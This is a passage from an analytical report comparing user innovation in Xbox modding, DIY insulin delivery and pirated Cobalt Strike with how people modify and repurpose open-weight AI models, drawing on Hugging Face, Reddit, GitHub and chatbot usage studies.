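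Schulz and Wagner interviewed six people from the modification scene and then ran an anonymous online questionnaire from March 15 to April 3, 2005. Two websites advertised it, one about Xbox modifications in general and one about running Linux on the console. They received 2,256 responses but could not calculate a response rate because they did not know how many people used the sites. Early and late respondents gave similar answers, which is weak evidence that people who ignored the survey did not differ much from those who answered it. All the respondents were male, and their average age was 23.

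Schulz and Wagner classed the roughly 20 percent of the sample who had contributed to unauthorised software for the Xbox as innovators, and the other 80 percent as adopters. The share of innovators is similar to the innovation rates in several of von Hippel's surveys, but it measures something different, since everyone in this sample had already modified a console or had somebody do it for them.

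"Kiddies" seems an unfair name for many of these adopters, because using somebody else's innovation still took some skill and effort. Sixty-eight percent of the adopters had modified their console without help, compared with 79 percent of the innovators, and most respondents had a console with an extra chip soldered into it.

Nearly 95 percent of respondents had installed XBMC, a free media centre written by users, which could store and play music and films far better than Microsoft's own software. Schulz and Wagner concluded that people modified the Xbox mainly to add functions. But 66 percent of adopters and 58 percent of innovators also said that playing pirated games was an important or very important reason. On average, respondents owned about 53 games, of which 13 were originals. The fun of hacking was important to 63 percent of adopters and 78 percent of innovators.

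These groups overlap heavily. If 95 percent installed the media centre and about 64 percent of the whole sample cared about piracy, well over half must have belonged to both groups. The community therefore does not divide neatly into hobbyists and pirates. Once the security mechanism was off, the same console could run a home-made media player or a copied game, so Microsoft could not stop copied games by blocking the modification without also stopping home-made media players.

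The innovators' reasons for writing software were mostly harmless. Ninety-six percent said it was fun, 88 percent wanted to improve their programming, and 87 percent liked solving problems together. Only 45 percent wanted prestige in the Xbox scene. However, 22 percent had worked on tools to bypass the security system, and innovators' attitudes to copyright did not differ significantly from those of adopters. Someone who enjoys the technical challenge can still supply a tool to thousands of people who mainly want free games.

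### Home-made insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and the right dose changes constantly with food, exercise and sleep. Many wear a glucose monitor and an insulin pump. An automated insulin delivery system connects the two with software that adjusts the dose. Patients and their families built such systems before any company sold one.

Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed an iPhone app called Loop in 2015. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) explains that the app predicts the user's glucose from recent readings, insulin and meals, then tells the pump, through a small radio device, to deliver more or less insulin. At first, Loop worked only with certain Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands, so patients depended on a weakness that a manufacturer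 would normally want to fix. Orders for the radio device suggested that up to 9,000 people were using Loop by February 2020.

In May 2019 the US medical device regulator, the FDA, warned patients against using unauthorised devices and combinations. It had received a report of a patient who needed medical attention after an insulin overdose. *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that the FDA had generally approved the individual parts of do-it-yourself systems, but nobody had tested or cleared them for use together. However, the patient's glucose monitor was illegally marketed, so the incident is not clear evidence of what happens when someone combines approved parts. JDRF, a diabetes charity, replied that most people with type 1 diabetes were not meeting their glucose goals and that a growing number had benefited from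 do-it-yourself systems.

A single overdose is weak evidence of how often harm occurs. When the FDA issued its warning, Lum and colleagues were already collecting better evidence by following 558 new Loop users aged 1 to 71 for six months. On average, the share of time users spent in the target glucose range rose from 67 to 73 percent. Thirty-five people had 51 episodes of severe low blood sugar, one of which the researchers attributed to Loop.

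That is a rate of 18.7 severe episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before the study. Such a large fall needs some caution, partly because participants recalled the earlier episodes, whereas the researchers asked about new ones every week and checked them against a definition. The study also had no control group, and 70 percent of participants who gave their household income reported at least $100,000 a year. The rate was higher than in trials of commercial systems, although some of those trials had excluded people with recent severe episodes.

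Later comparisons also supported the patients' systems. In a 24-week randomised trial of 97 children and adults, those given an open-source system spent 14 percentage points more time in the target range than those using a pump and monitor without automatic dosing, and nobody in either group had a severe low. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes to a commercial hybrid* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 young people on open-source systems with 55 on a commercial one. Time in range did not differ significantly over 18 months, and each group had one severe low. These were small numbers for judging rare harms, and a clinic had built and supported the open-source systems in this study. American and European diabetes associations now recommend that health professionals support patients who choose open-source systems.

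The patients' design also became a commercial product. MedTech Dive interviewed Howard Look, the founder of the non-profit Tidepool, whose daughter had used Loop since about 2016. In 2018 Tidepool brought the Loop source code into a documented quality system of the kind regulators require. It applied for FDA clearance at the end of 2020 and received it on January 23, 2023, according to a research abstract listed by Stanford Health Care. Lum and colleagues had collected their data partly to support this application. Tidepool thanked Racklyeft for making his work freely available, an example of free revealing. The FDA cleared only Tidepool's version, not the app that patients still assembled themselves.

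Sequel Med Tech now sells twiist, a complete insulin delivery system that runs on Tidepool's software. Medical Device Network reported that the FDA cleared it in 2024 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discussed new trial data that may also lead to clearance for type 2 diabetes. In Flowers's terms, this is adaptation and absorption, except that the users helped start the absorption.

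### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Security professionals use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate an attacker and test an organisation's defences. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* dates the program to 2012 and its purchase by the security company Fortra to 2020. Criminals want the tool for much the same reason that testers do. An authorised test and a real intrusion can use the same functions, and the difference is whether the network's owner has agreed.

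Fortra could choose its customers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* notes that the company had taken earlier steps against misuse. But vetting customers could not stop criminals from downloading pirated copies of older versions from illegal marketplaces.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked these pirated copies to families of ransomware, software that criminals use to disable computer systems and extort payment. Investigators had connected those families to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hospitals cancelled procedures and delayed chemotherapy. The pirated tool may not have been used in every one of these attacks, because the figure counts all attacks by the ransomware families. It was used in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, in which Microsoft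 says the attackers took over more than 80 percent of the IT system.

On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares information about security threats among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure. The partners then automated much of the work of finding and verifying unauthorised copies and notifying the companies that hosted them. Fortra's *Update stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed had fallen by 80 percent over two years. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) added that attackers' "dwell time", roughly how long they could keep operating, had fallen to less than a week in the United States.

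These figures come from Fortra and cover only observable copies. Criminals who hid their servers better or switched to other tools would also have lowered the count, so ransomware attacks may have fallen by much less than 80 percent. Still, this is a substantial result against users who had already ignored the licence. Fortra and its partners made the copies harder to use, without recalling any, by acting against the servers that the criminals relied on.

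### How far the comparison with AI models goes

None of these cases involves an AI model, but several lessons should apply to AI models too. One is that a useful adaptation and a harmful one may depend on the same technical step, as with the Xbox. If a user trains a model to discuss dangerous drug interactions without refusing, the model could help a pharmacist or someone planning a poisoning. A developer that makes such training harder will generally obstruct both.

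Having a need before most people do is also no evidence of good intentions. Loop's developers needed automated insulin delivery before companies sold it, and a wider market followed. But Napster's users wanted music downloads before record companies were willing to sell them. Flowers called users like Napster's "pariah" lead users because they reveal a trend that established companies would prefer to resist. A developer that studies its most inventive users still has to judge separately whether each use is acceptable.

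The cases also fit the prediction that a few innovators can supply many adopters. *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks* (von Hippel, 2002) argued that user networks can function without any manufacturer if some users have reason to innovate, some have reason to share the results, and the innovations spread cheaply. Adoption still took some work in these cases. A Loop user had to obtain a compatible pump and assemble the system, and most Xbox owners had to open the console. Someone who adopts a modified AI model may only have to download a file, so the ratio of adopters to innovators could be much higher than the four to one in the Xbox survey.

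The word "outlaw" fits people who repurpose AI models less well than it fits Xbox owners, who had to defeat a lock and sometimes used tools that infringed Microsoft's intellectual property. A company that puts Whisper into a hospital doesn't have to bypass a lock or violate the licence. Flowers's definition still covers the company, because it ignores a limit that the developer proposed, but the company has much less reason to hide. Many people who repurpose open-weight models should therefore be easier to find than console hackers were, at least where the use is legal and respectable.

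The success against Cobalt Strike would be hard to repeat with an open-weight model. Using an unlicensed copy of Cobalt Strike is already a violation, and the criminals' copies depended on servers that hosting companies could shut down. With an open-weight model, a fraudster and a schoolteacher both have lawful copies, so an investigator has to find out what each person does with theirs. Someone who runs the model on a private computer also needs no outside host. Takedowns are more likely to work against public websites that offer a modified model as a service.

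Developers also lack the control Sony had over the PSP, because a downloaded model keeps working without updates. A hosted model is more like Napster, because one company can shut off access. Strict enforcement may drive some users to open-weight models, as the lawsuits drove file sharers to Gnutella, if the open models are good enough for what they want to do.

The insulin case is an encouraging example of what capable users can achieve, but those users had unusually good conditions for finding their mistakes. A glucose monitor gives a new reading every few minutes, and the person who bears the risk is usually the user or the user's child. When a clinic adapts a speech model, the patient bears much of the risk, and an invented sentence in a medical note may look normal. Loop also took about five years to go from Tidepool's announcement to clearance. A developer may replace an AI model several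 times in that period, and each new version could behave differently in the same product.

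## How users modify open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can start changing it immediately, without first having to defeat a lock as Xbox owners did. The main part of the download is the weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model responds. Users commonly train the model further, add an adapter, merge it with another model, or compress it. These four methods differ a lot in cost and in how well the developer's stated purpose fits the result.

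Users can train a finished model further by repeating the developer's training process with new data. A developer makes a base model by having it predict enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the predictions are off. Further training changes the weights but not the model's size. Practitioners call it continued pretraining if the new data is a large amount of raw material, such as medical journals, and fine-tuning if it is a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

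Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory because the training software stores several extra numbers for each one. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, so a fairly small model with 7 billion weights needs about 112 gigabytes, while a good gaming card may have 24. Companies and universities can easily rent enough hardware, and individuals can too if they are willing to pay for a short run. Preparing data and checking results can cost far more than the training runs, as they probably did for Nabla.

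Once users train a model further, the developer's stated purpose may not describe it at all. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) lists models fine-tuned to write database queries, handle medical text in 50 languages, and role-play, all mentioned on a single internet forum.

An adapter achieves much of the effect of fine-tuning but leaves the original weights unchanged. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. A grid W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The user trains two thin grids, B (4,096 rows by 8 columns) and A (8 rows by 4,096 columns). Multiplying B by A gives a grid of corrections the same size as W, and the adapted model uses W + BA. Together, B and A contain only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W.

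The user ends up with a small file, called an adapter, that does nothing without the base model. Hobbyists can afford this kind of fine-tuning. One forum member reported fine-tuning a 34-billion-weight model on a single gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, far too little to adjust every weight. Another, promoting their own software, said it could bring the cost of a training run below 50 cents. The developer's model card still describes the base model accurately, but it doesn't cover the base model combined with an adapter, and a user can swap adapters within seconds.

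Merging combines two or more models that have the same internal layout, usually because they were derived from the same base model. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is the average of the corresponding weights in the original models. This requires no training data and little more than a computer with enough memory. The original models may have had different purposes, and neither developer's description fits the merged model. No one can assume that the original models' test results still apply, either.

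Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Rounding from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, small enough for a laptop or a recent phone. Quantizing a model takes little computing power, and most users don't have to do it because they can download someone else's compressed copy. The largest open models are still too big for most people to run at home, since a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

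A compressed model generally does the same job as the original, so compression is the only kind of modification that normally leaves the model serving the developer's stated purpose. The developer's test results may no longer apply, because rounding introduces errors, and Lee and colleagues found that people often published compressed models without a standard check of their quality. The model may also end up running offline on a teenager's phone when the developer expected professional operators.

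### Family trees on Hugging Face

People often modify models that somebody else has already modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the links that uploaders record between a model and its parent. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contained 147 models in five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

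Compressed models and adapters are much less likely than fine-tuned models to have descendants. Merges are rarer than the other kinds of derivative. Some family lines run to nearly 40 generations, but most are short. The researchers counted 191,072 links from a model to a fine-tuned child and 40,922 chains that continued to a grandchild, which implies that about a fifth of fine-tuned models came from another fine-tuned model.

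Each model on the site can have a task label, such as "text generation" or "image classification". Parent and child models had different labels in 23 percent of cases, but this figure is not a reliable measure of repurposing. It includes many uses that developers planned, since they release some models that fill in missing words largely so that other people can turn them into classifiers. It also leaves out many unplanned uses, since a model's purpose can change while its label stays the same. For example, a homework helper and a tool for writing scam emails would both count as text generation.

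Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. Their model cards are on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30 percent have cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically. Some uploaders change the licence too. A short card isn't necessarily bad, since it may link to the original, and Laufer and colleagues did not check whether particular warnings were kept. But a user of a model several generations removed from the original would probably have to search for the first developer's statement of purpose.

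The trees include only the relationships that uploaders recorded. A model that someone derived from another without saying so looks like a new family.

### Which derivatives people download

A published derivative may attract few users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) obtained Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user per day. More than half of the 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 2,875 models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Trained annotators examined these 2,875 to determine how each was made.

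Within the group, about two-fifths of downloads went to three kinds of modified model: those made by supervised fine-tuning (21 percent), those made by continued pretraining (16 percent), and compressed models (4 percent). Longpre and colleagues report that 7 percent went to models with two or more rounds of derivation, but their figures for second-round methods alone add up to 16 percent, so the 7 percent may cover only models with three or more rounds.

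These shares are an imperfect measure of how users modify models. The annotators counted any model that inherited another's weights as a derivative, including chatbots that companies fine-tuned from their own base models. The figures also cover only the most popular models, and hobbyists' work is probably more common among the rest.

The same group of models shows how methods have changed over time. The 2025 figures run to August.

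| Method | Share of downloads up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression by quantization | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar low-cost training | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The growth in compression has created intermediaries who repackage other people's models to run on ordinary hardware. Three such groups accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Their users get the model from the intermediary's page and may never visit the developer's.

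10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models whose makers had removed the safeguards and 8,164 redistributed compressed copies. These copies can stay available on other accounts after the original disappears. The paper relies on an AI classifier that nobody checked against human judgements.

### The people on r/LocalLLaMA

Lee and colleagues looked on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own machines, to learn why people modify models, which download records do not show. They started from von Hippel's account of user networks that innovate without a manufacturer.

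Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, dated March 10, 2023 to January 30, 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, chose 23 relevant topics, and sampled from the posts with the most comments. The size of the final sample is unclear. They report 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another, and the posts listed by topic in an appendix add up to 132. They don't explain the difference. The larger number of comments matches the reported average of 119 per post, so 2,270 may be the number the first author coded.

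A difference of ten posts hardly matters in a study of this kind, which is better at identifying people's reasons than at measuring how common each one is. One researcher did all the coding, Reddit's users tend to be young and male, and the busiest threads may not be representative.

Members wanted control over the tools they relied on. Some complained that unannounced updates to hosted models had broken their work. Others cared about privacy. One used language models in therapy and did not want patients' conversations to leave the building. Owning the hardware also made experiments cheap. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (fragments of words) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 from the cheapest hosted service.

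Some members disliked the refusals of commercial models and preferred versions without them for writing horror stories or for erotic role-play. These members were deliberately avoiding a developer's rules, but they may have been a fairly small part of the forum, since the coding recorded 219 remarks about building tools and 34 about censorship.

Lee and colleagues report that members thought fine-tuning carried little risk of misuse, because bad actors would exist with or without open models. But their codebook records 14 remarks that treat risk as high and 14 that treat it as low, which is not a clear consensus. Their example of high perceived risk is about companion apps isolating lonely people, so the two sets of remarks may concern different dangers. Twenty-eight remarks are also very little evidence about a forum where more than 61,000 people had commented. If most members do think misuse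 is unlikely, a warning in a model card probably won't change their minds.

The forum's best example of shared innovation is WizardVicunaLM. A member fine-tuned this language model and published it with the training method, but lacked the computing power to make larger versions. After commenters asked for other sizes, several volunteers donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, which they shared in compressed formats that more people could run. Because the work was shared, nobody had to pay for the whole project.

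Users did not always share their modifications. The makers of a voice assistant and of a phone app called PocketPal kept their code private at first, then released it after other members showed interest. Some of the Australian libraries had also kept their modifications to themselves.

### How open models differ from open-source software

Programmers who improve open-source software often send their changes back to the original project. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) found that this rarely happens with models. The study compared about 1.4 million software repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with about 1.4 million model repositories on Hugging Face. When an organisation had published the model, roughly 80 percent of the people who changed the repository belonged to that organisation and 19 percent worked for Hugging Face, leaving about 1 percent from outside.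 In an earlier study of software projects owned by companies, outsiders had made 57 percent of the changes.

Outsiders do modify models, but someone who fine-tunes a model normally publishes the result in a new repository, which doesn't count as a contribution to the old one. Ye and Zhou also report over 100 times as much activity in the average software repository as in the average model repository, but their software sample seems to favour popular projects. The median software repository had 16 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", while the median model had no likes.

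The two groups also discuss different things. Discussions about software were mostly bug reports (42.7 percent) and suggestions (28.2 percent). For models, the largest categories were problems with using the model (40 percent) and reports on how well it performed (22.3 percent). Ye and Zhou conclude that users of open models innovate mainly in applications, while software users help improve the product itself.

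Discussion topics are only indirect evidence for this, because a question about how to install a model is not an innovation. The researchers also interviewed ten practitioners, who agreed with the findings but had been shown them first. Their explanations are more persuasive than their agreement. One said their company had invested over $500 million in a year, 70 percent of it in computing, which no individual contributor could match. Others pointed out that nobody can review a change to a model's weights line by line, as programmers do with code, or give different teams separate layers to work on.

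Developers have a harder time foreseeing what users will do if users mostly innovate in applications. Improvements to a base model tend to serve purposes the developer shares, but a new application depends on the user's own circumstances. Users know these circumstances better than developers do because the information is "sticky", meaning hard to transfer.

### What repository counts leave out

A repository shows that somebody uploaded a file, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone uses it, and for what. In *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted 2.56 million models on Hugging Face on February 3, 2026, with 741,419 recorded links between a model and another that its maker had reused. Only 2.24 percent of models were linked to a Space, which is a demo or small application that people can open on the site.

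The other 98 percent may still be in use, since most Spaces don't list the models they use, and a clinic or a bank has little reason to build a public demo. The figure does show that making a derivative and putting a model into an application are different activities. Wang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how often people reused a model to make other models and how often they put it into a Space. In more than 90 percent of the links from 2023 onwards, the Space and the model belonged to different accounts. People also often built on models that were more than a year old, and a developer that looks for new uses only in the weeks after release would miss those uses.

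Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without anybody using them, while one download may serve an entire hospital. Private derivatives leave no public trace beyond the original download. The number of derivatives is also a poor guide to the number of innovators, because one account can upload thousands of automatic conversions.

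### How the five predictions hold up

The best-supported prediction is that some adaptations will spread far beyond their makers but most will not. The volunteers who scaled up WizardVicunaLM and the intermediaries who repackage models both show how easily a model can spread. Downloads are also about as uneven as the prediction implies, although the figures include original models as well as derivatives.

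Many people must have adapted open-weight models, because hundreds of thousands of derivatives are public. This supports the prediction that a large number of people will adapt models. The prediction also says they will be a minority of users, which can't be tested because nobody knows how many people use open-weight models.

As predicted, adaptation has grown as tools have become cheaper. Models from individuals with no listed affiliation accounted for 17 percent of downloads up to 2022 and 39 percent in 2025, and adapters became common over the same period. But base models also improved in those years, which would have attracted more people even if costs had stayed the same. None of these studies separates the two effects.

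No one has tested whether lead users adapt models first and give developers some warning of later demand. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA seem to be lead users. A test would involve recording what they build and checking whether ordinary users want the same things a year or two later.

Nobody has directly tested the prediction that developers cannot list in detail how users will adapt a model. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent, which suggests that users tend to change a model in similar directions. A developer might be able to predict those directions. But the comparison used tags and other descriptive data, which are partly produced by standard software, and two models with identical tags can serve completely different purposes. A better test would compare the uses a developer listed at release with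 what people had built a year later.

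## How deployers and users repurpose models without changing them

People can also repurpose a model without changing its weights, and with a hosted model this is often the only way. A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. The purpose of that text depends on the input and on what people do with the output.

The easiest method is to write a prompt. A deployer's software usually sends the model a system prompt, standing instructions that the end user doesn't see, before the user's message. Different system prompts can turn the same model into a French tutor or a debt adviser. Deployers can also add documents. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of different models. The average prompt had grown about fourfold, to over 6,000 tokens, while the average response was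 about 400 tokens. Programmers who submit large amounts of code account for most of the growth.

A deployer can also connect the model to tools, such as a search engine, a patient database or a payment system. The software describes the available tools in the prompt, and the model writes a request in a fixed format when a tool would help. The model still only writes text, but the software carries out its requests, which can include payments, and sends back the results so the model can continue.

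The software around a model determines what happens to its answers. In DriveVLM, a project on GitHub, a program sends sensor data to a model that can interpret images, then turns the answer into throttle and brake commands without human approval. In Medical-Assistant-Multi-Agents, a model suggests a diagnosis from a medical image, and the program waits for a health professional to confirm or reject it. Adding a few lines of code that require a person's approval can turn a use that a developer forbids into one it permits.

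### What counts as unintended

OpenAI built Whisper to recognise speech, so other uses are fairly easy to identify. But developers sell general-purpose models as able to help with almost anything, so calling a use "unintended" means little without a baseline. That baseline could be what the designers had in mind, what the company advertises, or what its terms exclude.

A developer's marketing and its usage rules can differ, as they do for health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) promotes ChatGPT as a way to navigate the healthcare system, and The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* notes that OpenAI had marketed its GPT-5 model for health questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a blood test is using it as advertised, but a clinic that lets the same model change prescriptions without human review breaks OpenAI's rules.

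The developer's published terms are the most practical baseline because outsiders can read them and check which version applied at the time. Outsiders can't check what the designers had in mind, and advertising rarely includes limits on use. But terms identify only the uses a developer has excluded, so they miss uses that the developer never planned but doesn't forbid.

### Decision-making software on GitHub

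In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) compared open-source projects with the terms of the models they used. The researchers chose 16 keywords, including healthcare, finance and drones, from the EU AI Act's descriptions of high-risk systems, and searched GitHub for matching Python projects. They narrowed the 12,523 results to the 173 that depended on a popular Hugging Face software library. They then read each project's documentation and traced its code to see what happened to the model's output.

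Forty-five of the 173 projects used models to make decisions: 16 in healthcare, 9 in autonomous driving, 5 in finance and 15 in other fields. Of these 45, 36 were fully automated and nine involved a person in the decision.

The researchers defined "decision" broadly. Their largest category, with 20 projects, was software that makes recommendations, included because bad advice can do serious harm in these fields. Only 25 projects fell outside that category, so at least 11 of the 36 "fully automated" projects made recommendations. Seven projects controlled physical systems such as vehicles.

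Forty of the 45 projects processed the model's output before acting on it. Some of this processing was a safeguard, such as a rule against prescribing incompatible drugs together, or a threshold that blocked an email only if the model was at least 80 percent confident that it was a scam. But the most common kind just extracted the answer in a format the program could read, which does not stop a wrong answer in the right format.

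Arshid and colleagues concluded that 25 of the 45 projects (about 56 percent) potentially breached the terms of at least one model. Of those 25, 14 used OpenAI's GPT models, 6 used Meta's Llama, 5 Google's Gemini, 4 Alibaba's Qwen, 2 Google's Gemma and 1 DeepSeek. The counts add up to more than 25 because some projects used several models.

The paper contradicts itself about open-weight models. The text attributes every potential breach to proprietary models, but 12 of the 32 entries in the table of breaches are for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, which people can download. The study therefore gives no reason to think that users of open-weight models comply any better.

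The legal analysis is also preliminary. For Qwen, the researchers quoted the terms of Alibaba's hosted chat service, which may not bind someone who runs the downloaded weights. Meta's policy forbids the unlicensed practice of a profession, but it is debatable whether a hobbyist who publishes a diagnostic program is practising medicine. In its Gemini terms, Google tells people not to rely on the service for professional advice, which reads more like a warning than a ban. The researchers consulted the terms in January 2026, but some projects used models as old as GPT-3.5, so their developers may have written the code under different rules.

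Code also can't show how people use a program. A hospital could have a doctor check every result outside the software, and some of these projects may have no users at all. The sample is small and comes from fields chosen because they are risky, so 56 percent is not an estimate of how often deployers in general break the rules. Still, the developers published their code. Unlike console hackers, they apparently saw little need to hide, perhaps because many had never read the terms.

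### What the usage records contain

Companies that host models can count what millions of people ask for. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify a sample of messages from consumer accounts. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that, in the same study, 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4 percent were games and role-play.

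Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges driven by an emotional or psychological need, such as coaching, counselling or companionship. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6 percent of conversations, and 27 percent of those conversations were about health and wellness.

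In the OpenRouter data, by contrast, role-play accounted for about 52 percent of the tokens processed by open-weight models, compared with 15 to 20 percent for programming.

| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Health | Emotional support | Companionship and role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts | Not shown here | 1.9% (relationships and personal reflection) | 0.4% (games and role-play) |
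| OpenAI, January 2026 | ChatGPT messages worldwide | Over 5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Conversations on free and Pro Claude accounts | Not reported | 2.9% (all affective conversations) | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | About 1.6% (personal guidance only) | About 0.7% (guidance on relationships) | Not reported |
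| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens processed by open-weight models through OpenRouter | Not reported | Not reported separately | About 52% |

### Why the shares are hard to compare

A use can look rare or dominant depending on whether usage is measured in conversations, messages or tokens. Chat software normally sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, so long conversations use a disproportionate number of tokens. In a hypothetical case where each exchange adds 300 tokens, a role-play of 50 exchanges uses 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 382,500 tokens, while a health question answered in one exchange uses 300. If 99 people each ask one health question and one person role-plays, role-play makes up 1 percent of conversations, 34 percent of user messages and 93 percent of tokens.

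OpenAI's health figures also depend on the unit. Over 5 percent of messages are about healthcare, but one in four of the more than 800 million weekly users asks about it at least once a week. More than 40 million people do so every day. The number of users is the more useful figure for estimating how many people might receive bad medical advice, while tokens are more useful for estimating the company's computing costs.

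The categories differ too. Anthropic excluded requests to write stories or fictional dialogue, and counted role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. OpenRouter's role-play category includes role-playing games, adult content and resources for writers, so it contains much of what Anthropic left out. Some counselling falls under health instead. Anthropic's 2026 figure of 6 percent includes questions about careers and money, so it doesn't mean that emotional use doubled from 2.9 percent.

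People also choose services that allow what they want to do. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, and found such role-play in fewer than 0.1 percent of conversations. Many open-weight models have looser filters, so part of the difference in role-play between them and Claude may come from users who went elsewhere. If so, a low share on one service doesn't show that its rules reduced role-play overall.

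*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) illustrates how much usage figures depend on the sample. It compares Australian conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, with OpenAI's global figures. Writing made up a similar share of work conversations in both, at 38 percent in the Australian sample and 40 percent in OpenAI's. But non-work conversations in the Australian sample were especially likely to involve self-expression, and only 7.7 percent sought practical guidance. People whose conversations end up in a public dataset may not be typical of Australians or of users generally.

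Automatic classification adds errors, especially for rare uses. The OpenRouter researchers could not read any prompts, so they relied on labels that Google's software had assigned to about 0.25 percent of requests. The software read at most the first 1,000 characters of each request, a small part of an average prompt. If a system prompt came first, the label may describe the deployer's instructions rather than the user's question. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the classifier for "expressing" had a precision of 0.35, meaning that only about a third of the messages it labeled as self-expression were labeled correctly.

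Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that if researchers ask a model to name a problem in every conversation and don't let it answer "none", it will find one every time. The company had given three outside research groups summaries of Claude conversations, some of which revealed violations of its policies. It shared most of these findings but removed descriptions of how users had evaded its safeguards.

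Most of these records also leave out deployers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers individual accounts through September 2026 and excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. Anthropic's studies covered its consumer app. A medical scribe or an automated trading program that sends requests through an API would not appear in either company's figures. OpenRouter handles such requests, but only for customers who choose to use an intermediary.

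Despite these problems, the records show that health is a common use of general assistants, while emotional support is a small share on the services that measured it. That small share can still involve many people, since 1.9 percent of 2.5 billion messages a day is about 48 million.

### How emotional support became an ordinary use

Emotional support was a minor use of ChatGPT early on. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) classified prompts that early users had shared on Twitter. It found that 37 prompts (0.6 percent) asked for life counselling and 2.0 percent were role-play, while 35.6 percent resembled web searches. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found that conversations in another early dataset were mainly about coding, business analysis, news and data analysis. People are probably reluctant to post their private troubles on Twitter,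 so the true share of counselling requests may have been higher.

By 2025, developers were studying this use themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned people to different kinds of conversation and different versions of the product. Among those who could talk about anything they liked, people with an engaging voice mode were significantly more likely to make small talk. The company's design choices therefore affected how sociable the conversations became, so users had not invented this use entirely by themselves.

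Anthropic said in a June 2025 report that Claude was "not designed for emotional support and connection". Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the report the company's first formal acknowledgement that people used Claude this way. In longer conversations, counselling or coaching sometimes turned into companionship, although the person had not come for that. A policy that asks users to declare their purpose in advance would miss these cases, because the purpose changes during the conversation.

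The companies responded with warnings, rules and changes to their models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned users not to treat ChatGPT as a therapist because their conversations were not legally confidential, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. By January 2026, Google's terms for Gemini included a warning not to rely on it for mental health advice. Anthropic began working with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, to improve how Claude refers people to help. Companies were also facing lawsuits over harm to chatbot users at the time.

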